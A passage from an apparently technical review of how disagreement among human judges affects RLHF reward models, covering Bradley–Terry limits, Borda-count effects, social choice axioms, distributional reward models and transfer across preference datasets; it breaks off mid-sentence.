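The 18% is Movva and colleagues' estimate, and the other percentages follow from the bell curve. People disagree by far the most about paragraphs versus lists. For a judge with the average weight, a response that is one standard deviation more paragraph-like wins 41% of otherwise even comparisons. It wins 51% for a judge one spread above the average and 31% for a judge one spread below. Practical suggestions tie with two other features for the second-largest spread, but almost everyone likes them, and people differ mainly in how much.

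The researchers split the judges into two halves and estimated the spreads separately for each half. The two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.77, so the estimates are fairly stable. They also support Zhang and colleagues' finding on format, which came from a different method.

Careless judging can also produce a spread in judges' weights, because someone who clicks at random has a weight of zero on every feature. This may partly explain why the most divisive features all have large average weights, while the five least divisive have averages close to zero. If all attentive judges had identical tastes, about a quarter of all judges would have to click at random to produce the spread for practical suggestions, which is conceivable. For paragraphs and lists, more than half would have to, so real differences in taste are a much better explanation there.

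### Groups or individuals?

Movva and colleagues also tested whether a feature's weight differed between groups of judges:

- **Country:** Judges in different countries differed most clearly over whether to draft text in prose or with a template. They also differed over traditional, authority-respecting advice, gradual preparation, sustainability and technology.
- **Gender:** The differences concerned paragraphs and lists, and an emphasis on well-being and relaxation.
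- **Politics:** The clearest difference concerned cultural or spiritual reflections, followed by sustainability, community, technology and food.

Weights for paragraphs and lists also varied with age and education. The researchers report how statistically reliable these differences are, but not their size or which group prefers what. They kept only English prompts, so the comparison of countries includes people in Brazil, France and Italy only if they wrote in English.

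The test treats every choice as independent, although one person may have made hundreds. A few prolific judges who like templates could then make that preference look national. *Who and What?* (2026) shows the effect of assuming independence in POPQUORN, a dataset of people's ratings of texts. When the analysis ignored who gave each rating, non-binary people gave significantly lower ratings. Once it allowed each rater to be generally harsh or lenient, the estimate hardly moved (from −0.235 to −0.229), but its margin of error more than tripled and the difference was no longer significant.

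Age appears to matter more than politics or ethnicity in the largest recent comparison. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 54. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

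These people chose their own topics, however, so part of the difference between age groups may come from what they asked. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were also too close to tell apart, so small differences in preference could move them several places.

People within the same group also differ a great deal. For the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. Each person chose between responses to 20 everyday prompts, most of which offered a secular and a traditional option or a similar contrast in values. The choices were used to place people on two value scales, and in every country substantial numbers leaned each way on both. Only about 14 choices per person counted towards these scales, so some of the variation is due to chance.

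A direct way to compare group and individual differences is to test which better predict a person's judgements. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's demographics, and from the text plus some of the rater's other ratings. They then tested it on new raters.

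Other ratings by the same person significantly improved predictions in all four large datasets. Demographics made a clear difference only in OpinionQA, an American opinion survey in which political affiliation naturally predicts answers. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result on five datasets with American raters. Language models could not predict individual ratings from demographics alone, but they learned from examples of each person's ratings.

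Most of this evidence concerns ratings of single texts, such as whether a comment is hateful. Sorensen and colleagues included chat preferences from PRISM, but about 8,000 choices were too few for a firm result. Still, demographics only weakly predict how a person rates toxic comments, so they probably don't predict much better whether that person prefers responses with bullet points.

Individual differences may also follow a few common patterns. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters in a toxicity dataset into two groups by values inferred from their ratings. This kept 60% of the useful information about individuals, and eight groups did about as well as a separate description of each person. Grouping worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements.

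### Same principles, different priorities

People who hold the same principles can still choose differently when two of those principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One response urges the user to see a doctor and mentions diabetes and brain tumours, while another says the user is surely healthy and just needs to relax. A judge who cares most about referring people to experts would pick the first, and one who cares most about reducing anxiety would pick the second.

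Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict, using 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". They had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair, if either, followed each principle better. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU's safety data, at least two principles favoured different responses in 15–20% of pairs.

To model conflicts between principles, the researchers gave each principle a priority weight, using the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of responses. A principle whose weight is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of their conflicts. In HH-RLHF, no principle won every conflict, but rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest priority. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the lowest, as one would expect from data about avoiding harm.

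Each dataset's labels come from many people, but Buyl and colleagues treat them as the work of a single "human annotator". The study shows that the labels allow for different priorities, but because it pools the judges, it doesn't show how much any two of them differ.

In PKU, which offers the clearest comparison, crowdworkers judged the responses separately for helpfulness and safety as well as overall. The order of priority was reversed for 26% of the pairs of principles between the overall and helpfulness labels, and for 32% between the overall and safety labels. People evidently weigh the principles differently when they are asked a different question.

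When at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other, judges sometimes still chose the other. Buyl and colleagues call this *arbitrariness*, and it occurred in 28.9% of these pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU. The word is too strong, because a judge may follow a principle that isn't on the list, or GPT-4o may have misapplied one that is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also went against the principles in 9.3% of these HH-RLHF pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, while GPT-4o, which had applied the principles, did so in under 1%.

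### Do experts agree more?

Experts sometimes judge differently from other people and agree with one another far more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 28 readers who have graduate degrees in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. On quality, the trained readers favoured human writing by nearly eight to one over text from a language model given only a prompt, while the general readers favoured the AI text. Agreement on quality (kappa) was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

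The two groups may look for different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identifies a group of mostly lay readers who prioritize readability and varied vocabulary. The low agreement among general readers could also mean that many had no strong view.

Expertise can also help people notice things in a response that others miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines conversations in which experts found a reply dismissive of someone's feelings. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated those feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The crowdworkers were probably mistaken, although having several people judge each conversation makes it easy for at least one to disagree with the experts.

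In mental health, however, experts can disagree widely about what makes a good response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses using the same scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where they differed on how much risk to accept and how directive a response should be.

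The psychiatrists' disagreements were systematic, with one rater scoring up to 1.69 points higher than another on a five-point scale. Each psychiatrist could explain the coherent clinical approach behind their ratings. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are, but *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) also reports near-chance agreement among experts choosing between responses based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Hiring experts may therefore reduce mistakes without making the raters agree.

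### Separating taste, error and ambiguity

A split vote alone can't reveal its cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a judge who considers some pairs carefully and labels the others by coin flip. If *p* is the share of careful judgements that favour response A, and η is the probability that a judge is careful, then:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

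Suppose A wins 73% of the votes. Everyone may have judged carefully, with 73% preferring A. Or only 57.5% of the judgements may have been careful, with 90% of those favouring A and the rest made at random. Comparing the labels with an expert's doesn't show which explanation is right, because a careful judge may have different tastes from the expert. Liu and colleagues propose checking how often judges repeat their own earlier choices, which someone flipping a coin would do only half the time.

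Few studies ask people to judge the same preference pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They were more consistent when they had first found one response "much better" than when they had found it "slightly better". The slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers excluded them when testing reward models. The result is tentative because only ten people took part, but it suggests that the strict divergence rates of 11% and 15% are better evidence of conflicting tastes than the headline rates, which include slight preferences on one side.

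Some judgements seem to express no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers call the first case a *non-attitude*, meaning the person has no real opinion to report. They think the person in the second case formed a preference on the spot, finding the answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

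The researchers classified 57% of 44 inconsistencies as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences formed on the spot. All of these ratings differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how often people are inconsistent. The classification depends on the researchers' view of whether a text gives people anything to have an opinion about. PRISM participants rated several responses side by side, so a score may have changed because the alternatives did.

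Removing inconsistent judges can change the result. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen out inconsistent judges in advance.

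When different groups of people find the same items difficult, it is a sign that the items are ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowdworkers classifying texts disagreed more on texts that had already divided another group of human annotators or a set of language models. Carelessness alone would spread disagreement more evenly across the texts. The crowdworkers also agreed less with the other annotators overall, which suggests that they made additional mistakes.

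The way people read may show when they are hesitating. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), judges who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses at least twice. This suggests that some split votes come from people who could easily have chosen the other response.

These checks don't detect a judge who consistently interprets the question differently from other judges. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. To find such differences, researchers can ask judges what they understood the word to mean, or test statistically whether different groups apply the same criterion differently.

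## When can one score represent preferences that differ?

One score can represent differing preferences if the reward model can infer from the prompt which preference applies. If the preferences differ because of who judged, or because of instructions the model isn't given, one score can't represent them, and training merges them into a compromise that may match nobody's preferences.

### Visible and hidden differences

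Suppose a response with a joke wins 70% of the time on a discussion forum and 30% of the time when people ask for advice. A reward model that reads the prompt can fit both figures by scoring the response with the joke ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the other response on forum prompts and 0.85 lower on advice prompts. These scores don't conflict because the Bradley–Terry formula only compares responses to the same prompt.

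Now suppose the prompts look alike, perhaps because the dataset doesn't record where each question was posted. If half the pairs come from each source, the joke wins 50% of the time overall, and the model learns a gap of zero, which is wrong for both sources. Adding the source to the prompt would fix this, but a larger network would not.

A single score usually hides differences between judges. Say 60% of judges choose a list over a paragraph with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.2. The list wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, so the model learns a score gap of 0.49. Its prediction of 62% is right for the whole pool but describes neither group. Always guessing the list gets 62% of choices right, while guessing from each judge's group would get 86% right. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has this kind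 of error however flexible its reward function is, and that their lower bound on the loss rises as the groups' preferences diverge.

### When the Bradley–Terry model fits

In the list example the model at least matches the overall 62%, because two responses give it only one percentage to match. With three or more responses, the percentages also have to be consistent with one another. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when every response has a positive number *h* such that

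$$\frac{P(A \text{ chosen}, B \text{ rejected} \mid x)}{P(B \text{ chosen}, A \text{ rejected} \mid x)} = \frac{h(x,A)}{h(x,B)}$$

Each option must have a number such that the odds that A beats B equal A's number divided by B's. An option's score is the logarithm of its number. Odds therefore multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. If A beats C only 70% of the time, no scores can reproduce all three percentages, even though the order A, B, C is clear.

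Pooling different people can break this rule even if each of them follows it. Suppose half the judges prefer A to B and B to C by 9 to 1, and therefore A to C by 81 to 1, while the other half are indifferent. Together they choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 74% of the time. Under the rule, the first two figures would require the third to be 84%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, in general, a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

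A single score per response is guaranteed to fit the preferences if the chosen and rejected responses for each prompt are drawn independently from two separate pools. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its share of the chosen pool and its share of the rejected pool. If A makes up 30% of the chosen pool and 10% of the rejected pool, its score is ln 3. If B makes up 20% and 40%, its score is ln ½, and A is chosen over B six times as often as B is chosen over A. Developers who generate their own pairs can do this by using one "good" and one "bad" generator. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may fit badly when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

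Training still produces scores when no exact fit exists. Pukdee and colleagues show what these are by rewriting the loss:

$$\text{loss} = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{A,B\})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))\big)\Big]$$

Here ω is the true probability that people choose A, and *D* measures how far the model's prediction is from ω, with zero for a perfect match. *C* and *Z* don't depend on the scores, so training finds the scores that give the closest available fit on average. The average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it, so a pair that appears ten times as often counts ten times as much when the percentages conflict. Two teams with identical judges could get different scores if they compared different pairs.

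Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They altered a set of artificial preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the closest fit the same. With 131,072 comparisons, models trained on the altered and the original preferences both came close to the expected scores. But their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the altered preferences and 2.8 on the original ones. More data brings a model closer to the best scores, but it can't remove the error that comes from using scores to represent preferences they can't fit.

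### A cycle that no score can fit

The majority's preferences sometimes can't be ranked, even when each judge's preferences are consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same percentages to show why scores fail. A win rate of two thirds needs a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps around the circle would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps between three scores always cancel out:

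$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

Cycles are a more basic obstacle than inconsistent percentages. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes preferences that no reward model can represent, because they contain a cycle, from those that some reward model can represent but the Bradley–Terry formula can't. In the second case, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair but gets the percentages wrong.

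Whether a reward model encounters a cycle also depends on which responses it can tell apart. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable loss into a part caused by treating different responses as the same and a part caused by preferences that no scores can fit. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can reveal more cycles. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a more detailed representation contains everything in a coarser one, the best achievable fit can't get worse, so any rise in loss with further detail must come from how the scores were fitted, such as incomplete training or limits on the scores.

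### Majorities, stakes and the Borda count

A reward model trained on pooled labels also doesn't account for how much each person gains from a response. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from response A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. If everyone chooses the response they gain from, A wins 60% of the time. The model therefore scores A 0.41 higher than B, even though the average gain is 0.6 from A and 4 from B.

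*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a realistic example. A chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

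The cause is hidden heterogeneity, or *hidden context*, as Siththaranjan and colleagues call it. They prove that standard training then ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which is named after a voting rule:

$$\text{Borda}(A) = \text{average over all responses } B \text{ of } P(A \text{ chosen over } B)$$

The proof assumes that the dataset has the same number of comparisons for every pair of responses and that the reward model can give any response any score. Under those conditions, the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

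No other training method can reliably recover the average gain from such labels. If the 60% had gained 10 and the 40% had gained 1, everyone would have made the same choices and produced the same data. Training does rank responses by average gain when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every response in the same way. The ranking goes wrong when some responses matter far more to some people than to others. But ignoring the size of a preference can also be useful, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

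The Borda count can also contradict a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red always beats green and wins 40% of its comparisons with blue, so it averages 70%. Blue wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other colours, so it averages 60%. Red therefore comes first, although three of the five people like blue best. Blue would win if green, which nobody ranks first, were removed.

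So the responses a team chooses to generate can change which one a reward model scores highest, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 20% of the questions, and the top answer for 9%. The data are survey answers rather than chatbot responses, but they reflect real differences of opinion.

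The Borda count tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason, besides deliberate safety training, assistants can feel like "the safe average". In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, an equally common type strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons, slightly more than the others, although they have the lowest average score.

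### How far do the impossibility results go?

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on how much a group loses when developers train an assistant on one pooled reward. The loss is relative to an assistant trained for that group alone, as judged by the group's own reward:

$$\text{loss to group } u \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

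The group's share of the judgements is η, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The theorem requires ε to be positive, which means that some other group is further from this group than from any remaining group. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features whose size is at most *D*, and that training penalises the assistant, with strength β, for departing from its starting model. The constants λ and *L* depend on the features and the assistant.

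The limit rises as a group becomes more distinctive or makes up a smaller share of the data. Its exact size is less certain because the proof sketch starts from a squared distance between rewards, but ε(1 − η) isn't squared in the final formula.

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of judges with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by 2 to 1, accuracy for the second fell to 49%. At 10 to 1 it fell to 42%, which means the model favoured the response that the minority rejected more often than not. The effect of group size is probably smaller among people, because simulated judges follow their instructions closely and real groups overlap more.

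The impossibility theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It applies to an assistant trained on a pooled reward, which can't be ideal for a group that wants something different. As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward for each group. They still train one assistant for everyone, but they train it to raise the score of whichever group it serves worst.

Another criticism comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine votes. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) treat judges as voters and ask whether training meets two basic requirements. First, if everyone prefers A to B, A should score higher. Second, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should follow that ranking whenever the model can represent it. They prove that reward models whose score is a weighted sum of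 fixed features can violate both requirements when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or similar losses.

It seems strange that a model could contradict a unanimous choice. Suppose it scores responses only on detail and warmth, and trains on three of them:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the judges value detail and warmth equally, so they rank A, B, C. The others want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they rank C, B, A. In every pair, the more detailed response wins two thirds of the time. The best fit spaces the scores evenly, which requires a weight of about 0.47 on detail and zero on warmth. A fourth response, D, is slightly warmer than C and very slightly less detailed. All the judges prefer D to C, but the model scores D lower. Ge and colleagues show that such failures can occur even if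 the training data includes every judge's full ranking, because two nearly identical responses have little influence on the weights.

Unanimity can fail partly because the model is limited. If it could give every response any score, training would produce the Borda ranking, which always respects a unanimous choice. A moderately more flexible model doesn't guarantee this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded weights. They also show that models that add up features respect unanimity under idealised conditions, in which the compared responses differ by equal amounts and equally often in every direction.

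Other methods can do better. Ge and colleagues propose one that ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, without ever contradicting a unanimous choice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than the usual way of training such models, including on real preference data.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to human feedback. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimity, avoid giving one voter all the power, and rank two options without being affected by a third. The Borda count fails the last requirement, as the colours show.

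It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and developers usually train the whole network rather than just weights on fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy think the requirement suits a short list of written principles better than a crowd, because large groups of judges rarely agree unanimously. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adds that some voting criteria have no clear counterpart here, since a reward model doesn't have to pick a single winner.

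### Do reward models notice disagreement?

Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences* with reward models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For one model, trained on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings, the average gap between scores was 1.57 for pairs on which the judges agreed and 0.86 for pairs that most of them called a tie. The gap was 1.22 for pairs with diverging preferences, or 1.34 if there were strong preferences on both sides. Divisive pairs therefore got a somewhat smaller gap than pairs with agreement, but a clearly larger one than ties.

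The size of the gap detected divisive pairs slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training Bradley–Terry models on every judge's label instead of the majority label made little difference (0.44 and 0.49).

A *distributional reward model* gives each response a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced a version that predicts a mean μ and a spread *s* for each response:

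$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function. If A's mean is 1 higher and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people choose A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 64%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on HH-RLHF and calculated how much of the variation in scores the text could explain. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgements alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements alone, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labelling which was which. The drop reflected the mix of instructions behind the judgements, which is a difference in how the dataset was collected and not in people's tastes.

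The spread of scores can also help identify harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into causing harm, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time using mean scores, but only 13% using the lowest 1% of each response's range. The second method penalizes responses that are helpful by one standard but harmful by the other, because the bottom of their range is very low. On ordinary helpfulness judgements, the distributional model was 66% accurate with either method, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%.

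Zhang and colleagues improved on this design by also using ties, the strength of each preference, and a judge's tendency to rate similar responses alike. Their best models detected divisive pairs with an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than Bradley–Terry models. The MultiPref model predicted choices as accurately as before, while the HelpSteer2 model's accuracy fell by about two percentage points. A detector with an AUC of 0.65 is still weak, suitable for choosing pairs to examine but not for deciding automatically which ones divide people.

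Researchers also can't tell from a split vote alone what caused it. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with only anonymous choices as data, standard estimation methods can't reliably measure how much people's preferences vary. A distributional model produces an estimate by assuming that the distribution of preferences has a particular shape. Researchers get much firmer evidence when they can link just two judgements by the same person.

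### When an average is the right target

A shared assistant that has no information about its users must treat them all alike, so it has to compromise between their preferences. Shirali and colleagues argue that it should aim for the highest average score across types of user. This approach may also be better than personalisation when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

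Shirali and colleagues' argument relies on scores having no fixed zero. Suppose one group scores A at 3 and B at 1, while another scores A at 0 and B at 1. A rule that protects the worst-served group picks B, because the lowest score is 1 for B and 0 for A. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but the rule now picks A. The average favours A both times. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they see no general reason to weight people unequally. Protecting the worst-served group is still possible, but it requires first deciding what counts as equally well served.

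Averaging preferences involves a judgement about how much each person counts. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently have larger gaps between their scores, so they count for more. Someone who mildly but consistently prefers lists could outweigh someone who cares a great deal but chooses less consistently. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine preferences is a social question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

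Ordinary training isn't designed to recover this average, although it may come close. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of judge, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. One trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. This works because, among unanimous labels, the odds of A are the product of each type's odds, and multiplying odds adds the score gaps. But developers need to know each judge's type and must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

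For the judges who differ over lists and paragraphs, the pooled win rate and the average score both favour lists, so an assistant that can't tell which group a user belongs to should use lists. The 40% who prefer paragraphs will get the format they like less until the assistant can learn what they want.

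## Does a reward model trained on one dataset judge another correctly?

A reward model usually judges a new dataset less accurately than a model trained on that dataset, but much better than guessing. When both datasets are about helpfulness, accuracy drops by about 8 percentage points on average. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because the judges of two datasets can want different things. The rest may come from the model learning cues that predicted people's choices in one dataset but weren't what they wanted, such as the writing style of a popular language model.

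### Accuracy on other datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same kind. They mainly studied training on labels from a weaker model, but for comparison they also trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset's original labels. Some of these original labels are not human judgements. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and the labels in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, come from a set of responsible-AI criteria.

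These are the accuracies of the Llama models on the three helpfulness datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 61.0% on HH-RLHF, 11.7 points below the 72.6% of a model trained on HH-RLHF itself. Since guessing gives 50%, the HelpSteer3 model still achieves about half of the other model's improvement over guessing. Its drop from 79.3% on its own dataset overstates the loss from switching datasets, because HH-RLHF is harder to predict.

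Qwen models gave similar results. Across both model families, training on a different helpfulness dataset lowered scores by 8.4 points on average, and by between 2 and 14 points in individual cases.

The harmlessness datasets look different:

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
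| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, both models trained on other datasets beat the one trained on it, and the same happened with Qwen. These gains lower the average loss for harmlessness to 2.0 points, compared with 5.9 when PKU-SafeRLHF is left out as a test set. Le and colleagues report an overall average of 5.2 points, but the result varies considerably with the pair of datasets. The test sets contain between 915 and 2,332 pairs, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 1 to 3 points.

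These datasets differ in their prompts, response sources, labelling rules and response lengths, so the accuracies can't show which difference makes a reward model less accurate on another dataset. The average chosen response has 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

A preference for longer responses is unlikely to explain poor transfer among the three helpfulness datasets. The chosen response is the longer one in 56–59% of pairs in each, so favouring length would help slightly in all three. It would hurt in the harmlessness datasets, where the chosen response is longer in only 34–43% of pairs. Le and colleagues did not test helpfulness models on harmlessness data or the reverse, where transfer is most likely to fail.

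*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and a collection from the company Skywork. The reward model trained on the same dataset as the test usually did best.

Such differences matter when developers use a reward model to improve an assistant's responses. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) had three reward models rank the same ten responses to each prompt. Two came from Skywork, and the third, UltraRM, had different training data. When two models' rankings differed more, steering responses towards a high score from one raised the other's score less.

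### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset overwrites general knowledge that the language model already had. Their remedy, *representation anchoring*, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the reward model for drifting away from it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{preference loss} + \lambda \times \text{average squared distance from the frozen model}$$

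The distance compares the two models' internal representations of the responses, and λ was 0.0001. A much larger λ kept the reward model so close to its starting point that it learned the preferences less well.

Replacing the original labels with a weaker model's lowered scores on other datasets by a further 1.15 points with ordinary training, but by only 0.23 with anchoring. The 5.2-point loss from changing datasets remains, since it occurs even with the original labels.

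Results for individual pairs of datasets vary a lot. When Llama was trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised its accuracy on HH-RLHF from 54.4% to 61.2%. For the same pair, anchoring lowered Qwen's accuracy from 59.4%, the same as the small model that had supplied the labels, to 56.8%. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this. When Llama was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on HelpSteer3, anchoring lowered its accuracy from 68.9% to 66.3%.

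### Margin and connectivity

Transfer may also depend on whether the training pairs contain the distinctions that matter in the new dataset. To test this, Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They kept a Llama model frozen and trained only a final layer, so each reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in Llama's representation of the text. They then tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs. A separate Skywork reward model had relabelled these pairs, so every model was compared with the same judge.

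| Trained on | Margin | Connectivity | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The *margin* is the gap between two responses' scores. If the true margin is 5, a model can misjudge it by 4 and still rank the responses correctly, but the same error can reverse the ranking if the true margin is 1.

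*Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs cover the differences found in the test pairs. Suppose no two training responses differ in whether they include computer code. A rule that rewards code and a rule that ignores it then fit the training data equally well, although they disagree on test pairs where only one response has code. Pukdee and colleagues look for the two rules, *f* and *g*, for which this problem is worst:

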